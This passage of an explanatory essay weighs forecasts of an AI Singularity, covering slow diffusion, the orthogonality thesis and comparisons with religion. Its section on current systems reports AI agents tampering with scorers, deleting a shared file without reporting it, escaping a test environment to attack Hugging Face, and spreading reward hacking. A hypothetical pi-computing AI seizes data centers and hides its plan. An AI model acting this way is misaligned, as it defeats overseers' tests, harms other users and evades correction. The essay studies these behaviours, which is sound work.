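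*AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, illustrates this with programming. The language model is the invention, and a code editor built on it is the innovation. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps. Much later, people might get used to having software written just for them. Testing the model gives little information about whether the editor is useful, and less about how people will live once everybody has one.

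Narayanan and Kapoor think each stage has its own speed limit. According to the British magazine Prospect, they expect AI to take decades to transform most fields, partly for safety reasons. They cite a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that looked accurate in its developer's tests. When hospitals used it, it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Self-driving cars took far longer than their makers expected because unusual situations keep coming up on the road, and engineers learn about these mainly by driving.

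The benefits of a new technology also take time because people have to reorganize their work around it. When electric motors arrived, factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large motor and gained little. The large gains came decades later, after they had rebuilt their factories around many small motors and retrained their workers.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, clarify that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. Electricity was a normal technology in their sense, and it changed almost everything. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI "transformative" but expect human and organizational change to limit the pace of transformation more than progress in capability does. They accuse many AI chief executives of technological determinism, the view that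 superintelligence will remove such bottlenecks, citing the prediction of a compressed century as an example.

That criticism is not quite fair to Amodei, who lists the bottlenecks himself and does not expect them ever to disappear completely. The two sides agree about more than their slogans suggest, but Amodei thinks a very capable AI would need years to find ways around the bottlenecks, while Narayanan and Kapoor think it would need decades.

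### Would better AI remove the bottlenecks?

Amodei answered the argument from slow diffusion in January 2026. He accepted that some businesses will take years to adopt AI, but said that companies were adopting it faster than any earlier technology. He expected start-ups to help the slow firms or drive them out of business, so slow diffusion would "merely buy us time". His argument is persuasive for accounting or advertising, where a new firm can win customers from an old one. It is weaker for medicine, because a start-up can outcompete a hospital but cannot replace the regulator.

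*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. This is logically sound, since a slow start can lead to many different outcomes. But it does not refute the claim about bottlenecks, because hospitals would still need to test a new tool however people classify it.

In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) thinks the only remaining disagreement is whether AI will eventually do everything a human can do, but better. If it does, no jobs will be left for people, and if it doesn't, some will remain. This may be true of jobs, but capability alone isn't enough to make lives better, because a machine with all the skills of a surgeon still needs a license, an operating room and a patient who agrees to the operation.

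If an intelligence explosion happens, Amodei's estimate may be too cautious and Narayanan's framework may no longer apply. A commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong discussion, objects that Amodei seems to assume 5 to 10 years of AI only slightly smarter than the best humans, without saying why progress would stop there. The commenter quotes a footnote in which Amodei expects AI to build better AI but thinks diminishing returns will make the effect smaller than people imagine. Narayanan (2026), in the conference talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, said his framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as AI improving itself. He added that no milestone in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work.

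### From theorems to downloads

In mathematics, AI has already produced results very quickly. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 of OpenAI's AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. They proved that the standard equations of fluid flow can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, under a smooth outside force. OpenAI and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster dispute the credit. In November, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, was also produced with AI.

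Hardly any of Amodei's limits apply to this mathematical work. A proof needs no patients or license, and a computer can check it line by line. Mathematics therefore shows how much intelligence can do when almost nothing else is scarce. This is good evidence that machines can make real discoveries, but we can't infer much from it about fields where other things are scarce. A proof about fluids also doesn't make flights safer until an engineer finds a use for it.

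Programming should be the next easiest case, because a programmer can run new code at once. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to *AI boosts worker productivity* (MIT Sloan, September 2026). Downloads did not rise to match. Somebody still has to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it. Downloads miss software that a company writes for itself, but they are a better measure of benefit than lines of code.

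There is a similar gap in company results. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. The figure is self-reported, and "any effect" could be tiny. Profit is also an unreliable measure of whether people are better off. Competing firms may pass the gains on to customers as lower prices, which leaves profits unchanged, and a firm can raise its profits by dismissing staff who then struggle to find work.

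The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centers had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%. Most of the money goes to imports, which do not add to American output. Including the extra spending that came with the stock market boom, he put the total at about 0.6%. These are mainly effects of building and financing AI, so they are poor evidence of how useful AI is. Productivity would reflect the benefits of using it, but Furman called the signs of a productivity gain "debatable and not large".

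Some people who follow AI closely also saw little change in everyday life. Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, wrote after a few weeks away for his wedding that it would have been easy not to think about AI at all. He thought most people had gained nothing very tangible from it, only small benefits such as fun images and better search. The historian of technology Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, thinks people are taking up AI in "the most normal way imaginable". These are impressions rather than survey results, but they fit the figures.

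Such results are evidence against the claim that benefits would follow capability immediately. They don't yet show whether Amodei or Narayanan is right, because both expect a period in which AI is far ahead of the institutions that use it. Factory electrification also brought little measurable benefit in its first years, and an economist who concluded then that electricity did not matter would have been wrong. Models also now improve faster than researchers can finish a study, so a careful result usually describes a system that its makers have already replaced.

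### Classrooms and clinics

Randomized trials can measure benefits to people more directly. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, June 2026) reports that eight weeks of teacher-led use of Google's AI tutor raised math scores by 0.26 standard deviations. That would move an average student to about the 60th percentile, and it is more than a year of typical progress. Google was assessing its own product, but the gain is large enough to take seriously. The strongest students gained most, so a tutor that helps the average student may still widen the gap between strong and weak students.

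Another trial, reported by Liu and colleagues in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (October 2026), found the opposite. It covered 30 instructors at a US university. Among sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 36th percentile. The two trials differ in country, age group and software, so we can't tell which difference mattered. Together they show that AI tutoring has no single effect, and that giving students a capable model can leave them worse off.

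Amodei's hopes are highest for medicine, where the wait for results is also longest. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) reports trial results for drug candidates that AI helped companies find. In the first phase of human trials, which mainly tests safety, 21 of 24 succeeded, well above the usual rate. In the second phase, which begins to test whether a drug works, 4 of 10 succeeded, which is about the usual rate. Ten drugs are too few to conclude much from, but so far AI seems to have been better at designing safe molecules than at choosing the right biological target.

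The best-documented success is rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu et al., 2025) reports a trial in which 71 patients in China took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The volume of air that patients could forcibly breathe out rose by an average of 98 milliliters in the group on the highest dose and fell by 20 milliliters in the placebo group. These results are encouraging, but each group had only about 18 patients, and 12 weeks is too short to show whether patients live longer.

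People planned and ran most of the work, so this is also not the virtual biologist that Amodei has in mind. But its timetable shows the delays such a biologist would face. Insilico took about 18 months to get from a target to a molecule worth testing, which it had by early 2021. It then took more than three years to learn how 71 people responded. A machine that designed the drug instantly would have saved only the 18 months.

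## Would a more intelligent system have good aims?

Amodei's estimates and I. J. Good's forecast both depend on powerful AI having suitable aims. An optimist could drop this condition if intelligence itself made a mind good. People who think more carefully sometimes behave better, so perhaps a mind far more intelligent than ours would also be far kinder. Eliezer Yudkowsky believed something close to this in his teens and early twenties, though he is now one of the best-known advocates of the opposite view.

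### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky came across the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1996 and decided at once to spend his life bringing one about. In 2008 he wrote a series of posts about where he had gone wrong. In one of them, *My Childhood Death Spiral* (Read the Sequences), he recalls someone asking how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral, since intelligence has nothing to do with being a good person. He took this for denial. He reasoned that he had used his own intelligence to work out his ethics, and that nobody could explain the prisoner's dilemma, a puzzle about cooperation and betrayal, to a chimpanzee. He concluded that superintelligence would bring "supermorality".

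The chimpanzee example shows that a mind needs some intelligence to understand ethics, but not that intelligence is enough to give it good aims. A skilled swindler also has to understand what other people feel and expect.

Yudkowsky (1998) gave a fuller argument in *Singularity Analysis*. He wrote that "questions of morality are questions of truth", and that truths survive better than lies in a mind that keeps redesigning itself. In his argument, an AI might have both arbitrary goals and rational goals, which it can justify by reasoning. Arbitrary goals lost in a redesign never come back, because nothing supports them, but the AI can always work out the rational ones again. He gave an 85% chance that there was some point beyond which the rational goals were certain to win. He called it "totally improbable" that a superintelligence would end up with arbitrary goals, including any that people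 had programmed.

The expectation that a more intelligent system would have good aims assumes that reasoning alone can justify some goals. It also leaves out that an AI has a reason to protect its current goals, because a redesigned version with different goals would do less to achieve them.

Even at his most confident, Yudkowsky predicted only that a superintelligence would be right, not that it would be good to people. He admitted that he had once promised ethical superintelligences without realizing that "the ultimate good could mean rendering down all of humanity for spare atoms". He thought our fate depended on whether superintelligences would need atoms, whether they would consider humans valuable and, if so, whether they would upgrade us by force. If they needed atoms and didn't value humans, he wrote, "we're dead". He said he didn't have "the vaguest idea" what the answers were.

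He still wanted to build one as fast as possible. Read the Sequences' *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* reconstructs his reasoning from 1997, which used expected value. If p is the chance that life has meaning, then

expected gain from building = p × (gain if life has meaning) + (1 − p) × 0

If nothing matters, all outcomes are equally good, so that possibility has no bearing on whether to build a superintelligence, however likely it is. If something does matter, a superintelligence could find out what it is, which humans have argued about for millennia without agreeing. Anyone who objected that a superintelligence might kill everybody was claiming either that killing everybody was right or that nothing was right, and in the second case building it could not be wrong.

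The second term does vanish, but Yudkowsky was wrong to take for granted that the gain in the first would be positive. He assumed, as he later put it, that "any mind that derived a should would be bound by it". He left out the possibility that human lives matter and that a machine could know this without having any reason to act on it. Once that possibility is included, the first term can be very negative.

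Yudkowsky slowly gave up the belief that a more intelligent system would have good aims. Around 2000 he began to study how to give an AI a morality, and at first he presented this work as a backup plan in case life turned out to be meaningless. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* treated benevolence as something that designers have to build. *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, on Read the Sequences, describes how the backup plan let him admit a 10% chance that he had been wrong, then 20%, without ever rethinking the strategy he had built on the old belief.

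In another post on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky says the real break in his thinking came when he understood the idea of an optimization process, anything that steers the world toward some outcomes and away from others. Natural selection, for example, produced both the human eye and the malaria parasite without a mind or morality. A superintelligence might be far better at hitting a target, but its skill would not determine the target. He later told the science journalist John Horgan that outcomes are "not good by default", though hard work could make them good (*AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*).

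### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this later view its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. One of his examples is an AI that wants only to calculate the digits of pi. Getting better at planning would not change that goal. The AI could learn everything people have written about ethics and use that knowledge only to predict what people will do.

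The thesis fits well with the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume's view that reason can tell us how to get what we want but not what to want. Bostrom thought the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong, because a machine might be superb at planning and still lack whatever else full rationality requires. He says "almost" because there are exceptions. For example, a mind that wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long, and a very simple machine cannot have a goal too complicated for it to represent.

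Bostrom also argued that very different final goals lead to similar intermediate ones. Nearly any agent can better achieve its final goal if it survives, keeps that goal, becomes more capable and acquires resources. Suppose the pi machine has 1,000 days to run and one data center, which produces a trillion digits a day. If it only calculates, it produces 1,000 trillion digits. If it spends the first 100 days getting control of nine more data centers and then calculates with all ten for the remaining 900 days, it produces 9,000 trillion.

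Suppose there is a 50% chance that its owners notice the plan and switch the machine off before it has calculated anything. The expected total is still 4,500 trillion digits. Taking the data centers remains the better plan unless the chance of getting caught is above about 89%, and the machine has a reason to lower that chance by hiding what it is doing. It doesn't need to dislike people or care about data centers for their own sake to choose this plan, and the calculation would be the same if it were making paperclips or vaccines.

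The example depends on the machine having a single goal that it can never finish. A machine whose goal was to compute a million digits and then stop would have little use for ten data centers. If it also had the goal of obeying its owners, it would count the theft as a failure. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested the general claim in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), using decision theory and an agent with randomly chosen desires. He found that such an agent tends to preserve its desires and keep its options open, but found no general tendency to acquire resources. He concluded that the argument gives at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe.

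Developers do not pick an AI's goals at random. The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, and it gives no reason to think that the minds people build will have bad aims. Someone who predicts disaster has to argue separately that developers will fail to give an AI good aims and that the AI will then be too powerful for anyone to stop. But if the thesis is true, intelligence does not guarantee goodness.

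### Would intelligent minds discover moral truth?

Moral realists believe that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks about them. Some of them expect good reasoners to converge on moral truth, much as mathematicians converge on theorems.

In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), the philosopher Peter Singer compared reasoning to an escalator that can carry people further than they meant to go. Early humans had to justify their behavior to their group, and a justification has to appeal to something others can accept. Once people were in the habit of giving reasons, they struggled to find a good one for treating an outsider's pain as less important. On Singer's account, this helps explain why moral concern has spread from the tribe to the nation and then to all of humanity, and why it should spread to animals.

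Human evolution seems to support this. Natural selection shaped our brains for survival and reproduction, but people have used them to prove theorems with no practical use and to conclude that they should help strangers who can never repay them. If general reasoning led people to aims beyond survival and reproduction, it might lead an AI to aims beyond calculating pi. It would also be odd if a machine understood physics, economics and human psychology better than anyone yet failed to notice that agony is bad. By the same comparison with evolution, though, an AI might also outgrow the good aims its developers gave it.

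In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers discussed when intelligent systems might converge on good aims. If Hume was right that values are independent of intelligence, a superintelligence's values will depend on how it started out. If Kant was right that reason requires morality, a sufficiently rational machine might be moral. Chalmers did not rely on Kant being right. He considered how people might shape the values of the first systems, and suggested running early AI inside simulated worlds cut off from our own. He acknowledged that a perfectly sealed world would be useless, because nobody outside could learn anything from it.

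Expecting a good outcome from convergence requires more than moral realism, the view that there are moral truths. A superintelligence would also have to discover those truths and be motivated by them strongly enough to override its other goals. Finally, acting on them would have to be good for humans.

The step from knowing what is right to doing it is the hardest to defend. Internalism is the view that sincere moral judgments necessarily motivate the person who makes them. Yudkowsky told Horgan that if this were true of morality, all sufficiently advanced AIs would be "inevitably nice". But plenty of people believe they ought to give more to charity and don't. Psychopaths can often say which acts are wrong, but this has little effect on what they do. An internalist can reply that psychopaths don't fully understand what "wrong" means, but it is hard to see why a machine would need that full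 understanding to be brilliant at planning.

Optimists also tend not to ask whether the moral truth would favor us. If morality required creating as much happiness as possible, a perfectly moral machine might replace humans with beings that are easier to make happy. Kant's ethics would be safer for people, because it forbids using a person merely as a means.

Someone who doubts that intelligence leads to good aims can accept that moral truths exist and that a superintelligence would know them. They only need to claim that a very capable mind could know what is right and not care, which is much easier to defend than the claim that every such mind would care. Highly intelligent systems may still converge on good aims, but a forecast that depends on this assumes an answer to one of the oldest unsettled disputes in philosophy.

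### Bad outcomes without bad aims

Even if every AI does exactly what its owner wants, the result could be bad, because nobody decides what a whole economy does.

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom argued against the belief that evolution reliably leads to more valuable forms of life. He imagined uploads, human minds copied into computers, that can duplicate and edit themselves. In one scenario, they save effort by handing more and more of their thinking to standard software modules, until the economy is enormously productive but nobody in it is conscious. In another, minds that only work outcompete those that spend time on humor, art, play and love. Effective accelerationists, by contrast, assume that conscious minds will have the evolutionary advantage.

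Even a small difference in growth rates can eventually leave the slower group with a tiny share of the total wealth. Suppose two groups start out equally rich, and one reinvests everything and grows by 10% a year, while the other spends a little on music and friendship and grows by 9%. After 100 years the first group is about two and a half times as rich as the second. After 500 years the second has about 1% of the total, though nobody has attacked it or wished it harm. It is also far richer than when it started, so its small share is a disaster only if the groups compete for something limited, such as land or energy. Bostrom thought that people could prevent such an outcome, but that under some conditions this would require worldwide coordination to change which traits evolution favors.

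Jan Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about the nearer future in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so ordinary people have power beyond the vote. A strike, for instance, works because the employer needs the strikers. If AI does most of the work, a government could raise most of its money from AI companies, as some oil states do from oil, and would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Losing power in one area also makes losing it in another more likely, because companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence laws and the media. Each decision can be sensible for the person making it, since a manager who refuses to replace staff may lose the business to a competitor who does. Kulveit and colleagues think that people could permanently lose control this way, and perhaps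 die out, without any AI trying to seize power.

One reply is that people with loyal and very capable AI could ask it to warn them and help them coordinate. This would help, and is a good reason not to assume disempowerment is inevitable. But a warning does not change anyone's incentives. Fishing fleets have continued to fish stocks they knew were collapsing, because a boat that stayed in port would only have left the fish to the others.

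### What current systems do

No current model is a superintelligence, but tests of current models can show whether more capable models also behave better. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan began publishing test results, including how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks (Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*). Each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent assigned to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

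| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so the exact order of the leaders is uncertain, but chance can't explain the gap between the top and the bottom. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it says it pays for the public ones itself.

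The spread in cheating rates suggests that a model's conduct depends heavily on how developers train it. All of these models can write software and carry out long tasks, yet some cheat in more than half of their runs and others almost never do. The results alone do not prove this, because the models that cheated least are also among the most capable, and someone who believes that intelligence brings goodness could cite the same table.

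The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found evidence against that reading in July 2026. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports on tests in which models had to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated system, within set rules. Every model tried to cheat at least some of the time, and more capable models did not clearly do so more or less often. AISI concluded that training techniques substantially shape this behavior. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI tested five models, which is too few to rule out a modest trend.

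AISI also saw models write out reasoning about whether an action would be cheating, and then take the action anyway. This is weak evidence about moral motivation, because such reasoning may not reflect anything like a belief. But one would expect this behavior if a system can recognize a rule without caring about it.

The same model can also behave differently without becoming more or less intelligent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on six leading models, with 20,111 agents in all. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. On a new problem, 70% of the agents shown an accepted cheat went on to cheat again, compared with 32% of those shown an empty record.

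Some cheating also resembles the pi machine's theft of data centers. In July 2026, according to Faisal, OpenAI agents trying to score highly on a cybersecurity test escaped from their offline test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer.

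A low cheating rate also doesn't show that a model has good aims. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, describes a model that sees how to fake a passing result, reasons that a grader would probably catch it, and does the work properly. On Gray Swan's test, it would look the same as a model that never thought about the grader. The two would behave differently only when they could cheat without being caught, which a superintelligence might nearly always be able to do.

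## Is belief in the Singularity a religion in disguise?

Neither a law of progress nor intelligence itself guarantees that the Singularity will end well, yet some people are certain it will. A common explanation is that they have kept a religious hope but replaced God with a computer. In *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, the humanist chaplain Greg Epstein compares the tech world's fixation on AI to a faith with gods, moral codes and threats of damnation. Critics' more specific charge is millenarianism, the belief that a coming total transformation will end the present order and begin a perfect one.

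The resemblance is often close. Whether it gives anybody a reason to doubt the forecast is a separate matter.

### Geraci's three marks

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, has made the most detailed comparison. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) starts from ancient Jewish and Christian texts such as the Book of Revelation. Their writers felt alienated from a world in which evil made good people suffer. They expected God to replace it soon with a heavenly kingdom, where the saved would live forever in glorified, angelic bodies. Geraci finds the same alienation, heavenly new world and transformed bodies in popular books by Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec.

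In these books, biology replaces evil as the source of human suffering. People learn slowly, forget quickly and die after a few decades. Moravec thought the worst thing about death was the "wanton loss of knowledge and function". Heaven is cyberspace, where minds copied into machines can learn whatever they like. Moravec expected these minds to spread across the universe and leave behind "a subtler world, with less action and even more thought", much as Kurzweil expects the universe to wake up. The new bodies are robots at first, but Kurzweil wrote that in a virtual environment "a virtual body will do just fine". Both men also expect to bring back the dead, by simulating them so accurately that the copies are as good as the originals.

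In *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, Geraci and Robinson (2019) add that the Christian and AI stories can both end in two stages. In Revelation, Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years before God creates the New Jerusalem. In the AI version, technology first produces a paradise on Earth and later does away with biological life.

Some of these parallels are loose. Almost everyone who visits a doctor is dissatisfied with the limits of the body, so alienation alone doesn't make a person apocalyptic. The parallels are much more distinctive in combination, but the combination appears mainly among people who expect to upload their minds. Geraci notes that the engineer Kevin Warwick expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies, and I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on uploading. The comparison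 therefore fits Moravec and Kurzweil well, but not everyone who expects a Singularity.

Geraci also thinks Western writers expect a machine heaven because they grew up among Jewish and Christian ideas, and he offers Japan as a contrast. Followers of Shinto, Japan's indigenous religion, find sacred power in rocks, trees and manufactured things. Shinto priests performed rituals when factories introduced their first robots, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature. In Geraci's account, the Japanese welcomed robots into the existing world, while Moravec and Kurzweil hoped robots would help them leave it. This is some evidence that religion shapes what people expect from machines, although Japan and the United States differ in many other ways.

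### Technology as salvation

In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the historian David Noble traced the hope much further back, to the ninth century, when the philosopher John Scotus Eriugena wrote that the practical crafts could help people recover the perfection Adam lost in Eden. Noble argued that monks, alchemists and early scientists passed this hope on to the engineers who built space rockets and AI.

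The sociologist James Hughes calls Noble's book "somewhat overwrought". Nearly everybody in medieval Europe was religious, including people who had no interest in machines, so finding piety among the inventors does not show that piety made them invent.

Hughes borrows three types of millennialism from Christian theology in *Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats*, a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Premillennialists believe the world will get much worse until Christ returns, and that people can't change when or how this happens. Postmillennialists believe people have to build the good world themselves. Amillennialists believe the transformation is already under way, usually through an institution such as the Church, even though bad things still happen.

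Believers in the Singularity are hard to sort into these types. *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism* (Crockford, 2021) compares the optimists to postmillennialists, because they expect people to create the golden age through gradual work. Hughes thinks most of them believe that wars, bans and incompetence can hardly slow technological progress, a view closer to premillennialism. Someone who says the Singularity has already begun sounds more like an amillennialist.

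Hughes's four warning signs are more useful than the types, because a person can check for them in his or her own thinking:

| Tendency | What the person believes | The bias |
|---|---|---|
| Utopian | History is leading to a wonderful end | Underestimating dangers |
| Apocalyptic | History is leading to a cataclysm | Overestimating dangers |
| Fatalist | Nothing people do will change the ending | Passivity |
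| Messianic | One person, group or project has a unique part in saving the world | Neglecting politics and everyone else's efforts |

Hughes thinks people who show one of these signs are sometimes right. For example, fear of a cataclysm was reasonable during the Cuban missile crisis. He also thinks millenarian hopes have sometimes done good, because they gave people the courage to act together against long odds, as in the American civil rights movement.

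### The TESCREAL thesis

Syed Mustafa Ali, who contributed to the same symposium as Geraci and Robinson, objected that Geraci's account leaves out race and colonialism. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a related concern central to their own account. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements they think belong together. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human limits, and extropians were an especially optimistic branch. Singularitarians expect the Singularity or work toward it. Cosmists, in the modern sense, want intelligence to spread through space. Rationalists are an online community that tries to reason better, effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with their money and time, and longtermists give great moral weight to people who will live in the far future.

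Gebru and Torres argue that these movements grew out of twentieth-century eugenics and that they give Silicon Valley an excuse to build AI however much it harms people now. If the whole future of humanity is at stake, a biased algorithm or a polluted river seems minor. They apply this argument both to people who expect AI to bring utopia and to "doomers", who expect it to kill everyone, and they see both expectations as products of the same secular religion. Many doomers, they say, think somebody will build AI anyway and conclude that careful people should build it first.

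Parts of the history are accurate. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was president of the British Eugenics Society a few years later. Some of the movements also share members, and Nick Bostrom has influenced several of them.

The main objection to the term TESCREAL is that the seven philosophies it covers are not one movement. Ozy Brennan argued in the magazine *Asterisk* that Gebru and Torres treat different philosophies as a single block and take thought experiments out of context. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said he had never met a cosmist, though the label associates him with them. Hughes and Eli Sennesh called TESCREAL a conspiracy theory that lumps together mutually exclusive ideas, although Hughes himself finds millenarian patterns in Singularity belief.

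The acronym is a reasonable shorthand for a social scene in which people read the same books and sometimes take money from the same donors. It's much less useful for predicting what its members want, since some want to build superintelligence as fast as possible and others want an international treaty to stop it. Huxley is an intellectual ancestor of both sides, but that doesn't help anyone decide which side is right.

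### What does a likeness prove?

A resemblance between two beliefs may not show that one came from the other. *Secular Apocalyptic Thought* (Jones, 2022) describes an old dispute about this. In the 1940s the philosopher Karl Löwith argued that the modern belief in progress is Jewish and Christian hope in secular form. Hans Blumenberg replied in 1966 that the two have different structures, because in Christian prophecy something from outside breaks into history and ends it, whereas believers in progress extend into the future something they already see around them. Blumenberg also complained that people called modern ideas secularized religion to make them seem illegitimate.

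By Blumenberg's standard, Kurzweil is mostly a believer in progress, because he predicts the future by extending a curve. However, he also calls the result a "rupture in the fabric of human history". The strong event horizon view, that the future becomes absolutely unpredictable, looks more like prophecy.

Jones shows how easily scholars can find religion where there is none. When George W. Bush announced strikes on Afghanistan in 2001, he said that terrorists might burrow deeper into caves. Two scholars took this as a reference to Revelation, in which the powerful hide in caves from the wrath of God. Jones thinks Bush only meant that the Taliban hid in caves. He proposes that scholars call a secular thinker apocalyptic only if the thinker openly mentions religious apocalyptic ideas and their appeal. The futurist John Smart easily meets this test, because he often compares his own forecast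 to Teilhard's Omega Point. I. J. Good does not meet it. Kurzweil probably does, because he has called his work a "spiritual quest", written of the need for a new religion, and printed a joke photograph of himself as a street prophet holding a sign that reads "The Singularity is near".

Even if belief in the Singularity did come from religion, it could still be true. Georges Lemaître, the physicist who first proposed what we now call the Big Bang, was a Catholic priest, and the astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked the theory partly because it reminded him of Genesis. Radio astronomers settled the matter in the 1960s by detecting radiation left over from the Big Bang, evidence that did not depend on Lemaître's religion.

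Singularity Utopia (2011), a pseudonymous campaigner, makes the same point less politely in *Will the “Geek Rapture” Nonsense Ever Stop?*, writing that a cheetah and a car are both fast, but a car is not a cheetah. This is a fair reply to lists such as First Things' *The “Rapture” and the “Singularity” Have Much in Common*, which begins by observing that both events are supposed to occur at a specific moment. A solar eclipse also occurs at a specific moment, so this similarity does not by itself make the Singularity a religious idea.

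Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, makes the inference these replies warn against. Thelot divides millenarian stories into six stages: a corrupted world, a prophecy, a time of troubles, a threat to human survival, a rescue and a utopia. Warnings about superintelligence fit this pattern, and Thelot concludes that they matter less for policy than as an expression of ancient anxieties. But warnings about the year 2000 computer bug also fitted much of the pattern, and the bug was real. Programmers had stored years as two digits, so computers might take 2000 for 1900. Some Christians saw the bug as a sign of the End Times, and survivalists bought generators, guns and food. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs and new systems. Very few failures followed, as Crockford notes, and people still disagree about how many the repairs prevented. The resemblance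 to millenarian stories gave engineers no information about whether their software would fail.

People who expect a Singularity have debated for years whether their belief is a religion in disguise, and one reply was titled "Rapture of the Nerds, Not". In one of these debates, a defender pointed out that Christians rely on revelation, whereas arguments for the Singularity are public and anyone can check them. The critic accepted this, but said that the likeness should still make people wary of giving the idea more attention than its evidence deserves. Another participant remarked that if the Singularity is a religion, it is the only one with a plausible mechanism of action. That is true of the intelligence explosion, but nobody has an equally plausible mechanism for the happy ending, which is the part of the belief that most resembles heaven.

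### Wanting it to be true

The critic's stronger argument is that the promise of eternal life would give people a motive to believe in the Singularity even if the evidence for it were poor. Kurzweil, for instance, has often said he hopes to re-create his father, who died in 1970, from letters and other records.

People's belief in a claim can be weaker evidence for it when they have a motive to believe it. Suppose an outsider gives a forecast a 20% chance of being true and then learns that a group of engineers accept it. If the engineers would accept it 80% of the time if it were true and 10% if it were false, their agreement is eight times as likely if the forecast is true, and the outsider's estimate should rise to 67%. Now suppose the engineers would also live forever if the forecast came true. They might accept it 90% of the time if it were true and 60% if it were false. Their agreement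 is then only 1.5 times as likely if the forecast is true, and the estimate should rise to 27%.

The numbers are invented, but they show how a motive can make the engineers' confidence weaker evidence. The motive gives no reason to go below the original 20%, and it doesn't affect evidence that doesn't depend on their judgment, such as a computer-checked proof.

It's also easy to see motives that aren't there. The technology writer Kevin Kelly suggested in 2007 that most people who predict electronic immortality expect it within their own lifetimes. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala found no such pattern when they compared a larger set of AI predictions with the predictors' ages. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, a skeptic, admits in *The Singularity Is Far* that his perceptions are as colored by emotion as Kurzweil's. He concludes that both sides have a duty to give reasons that are "open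 to refutation and revision".

### When a date passes

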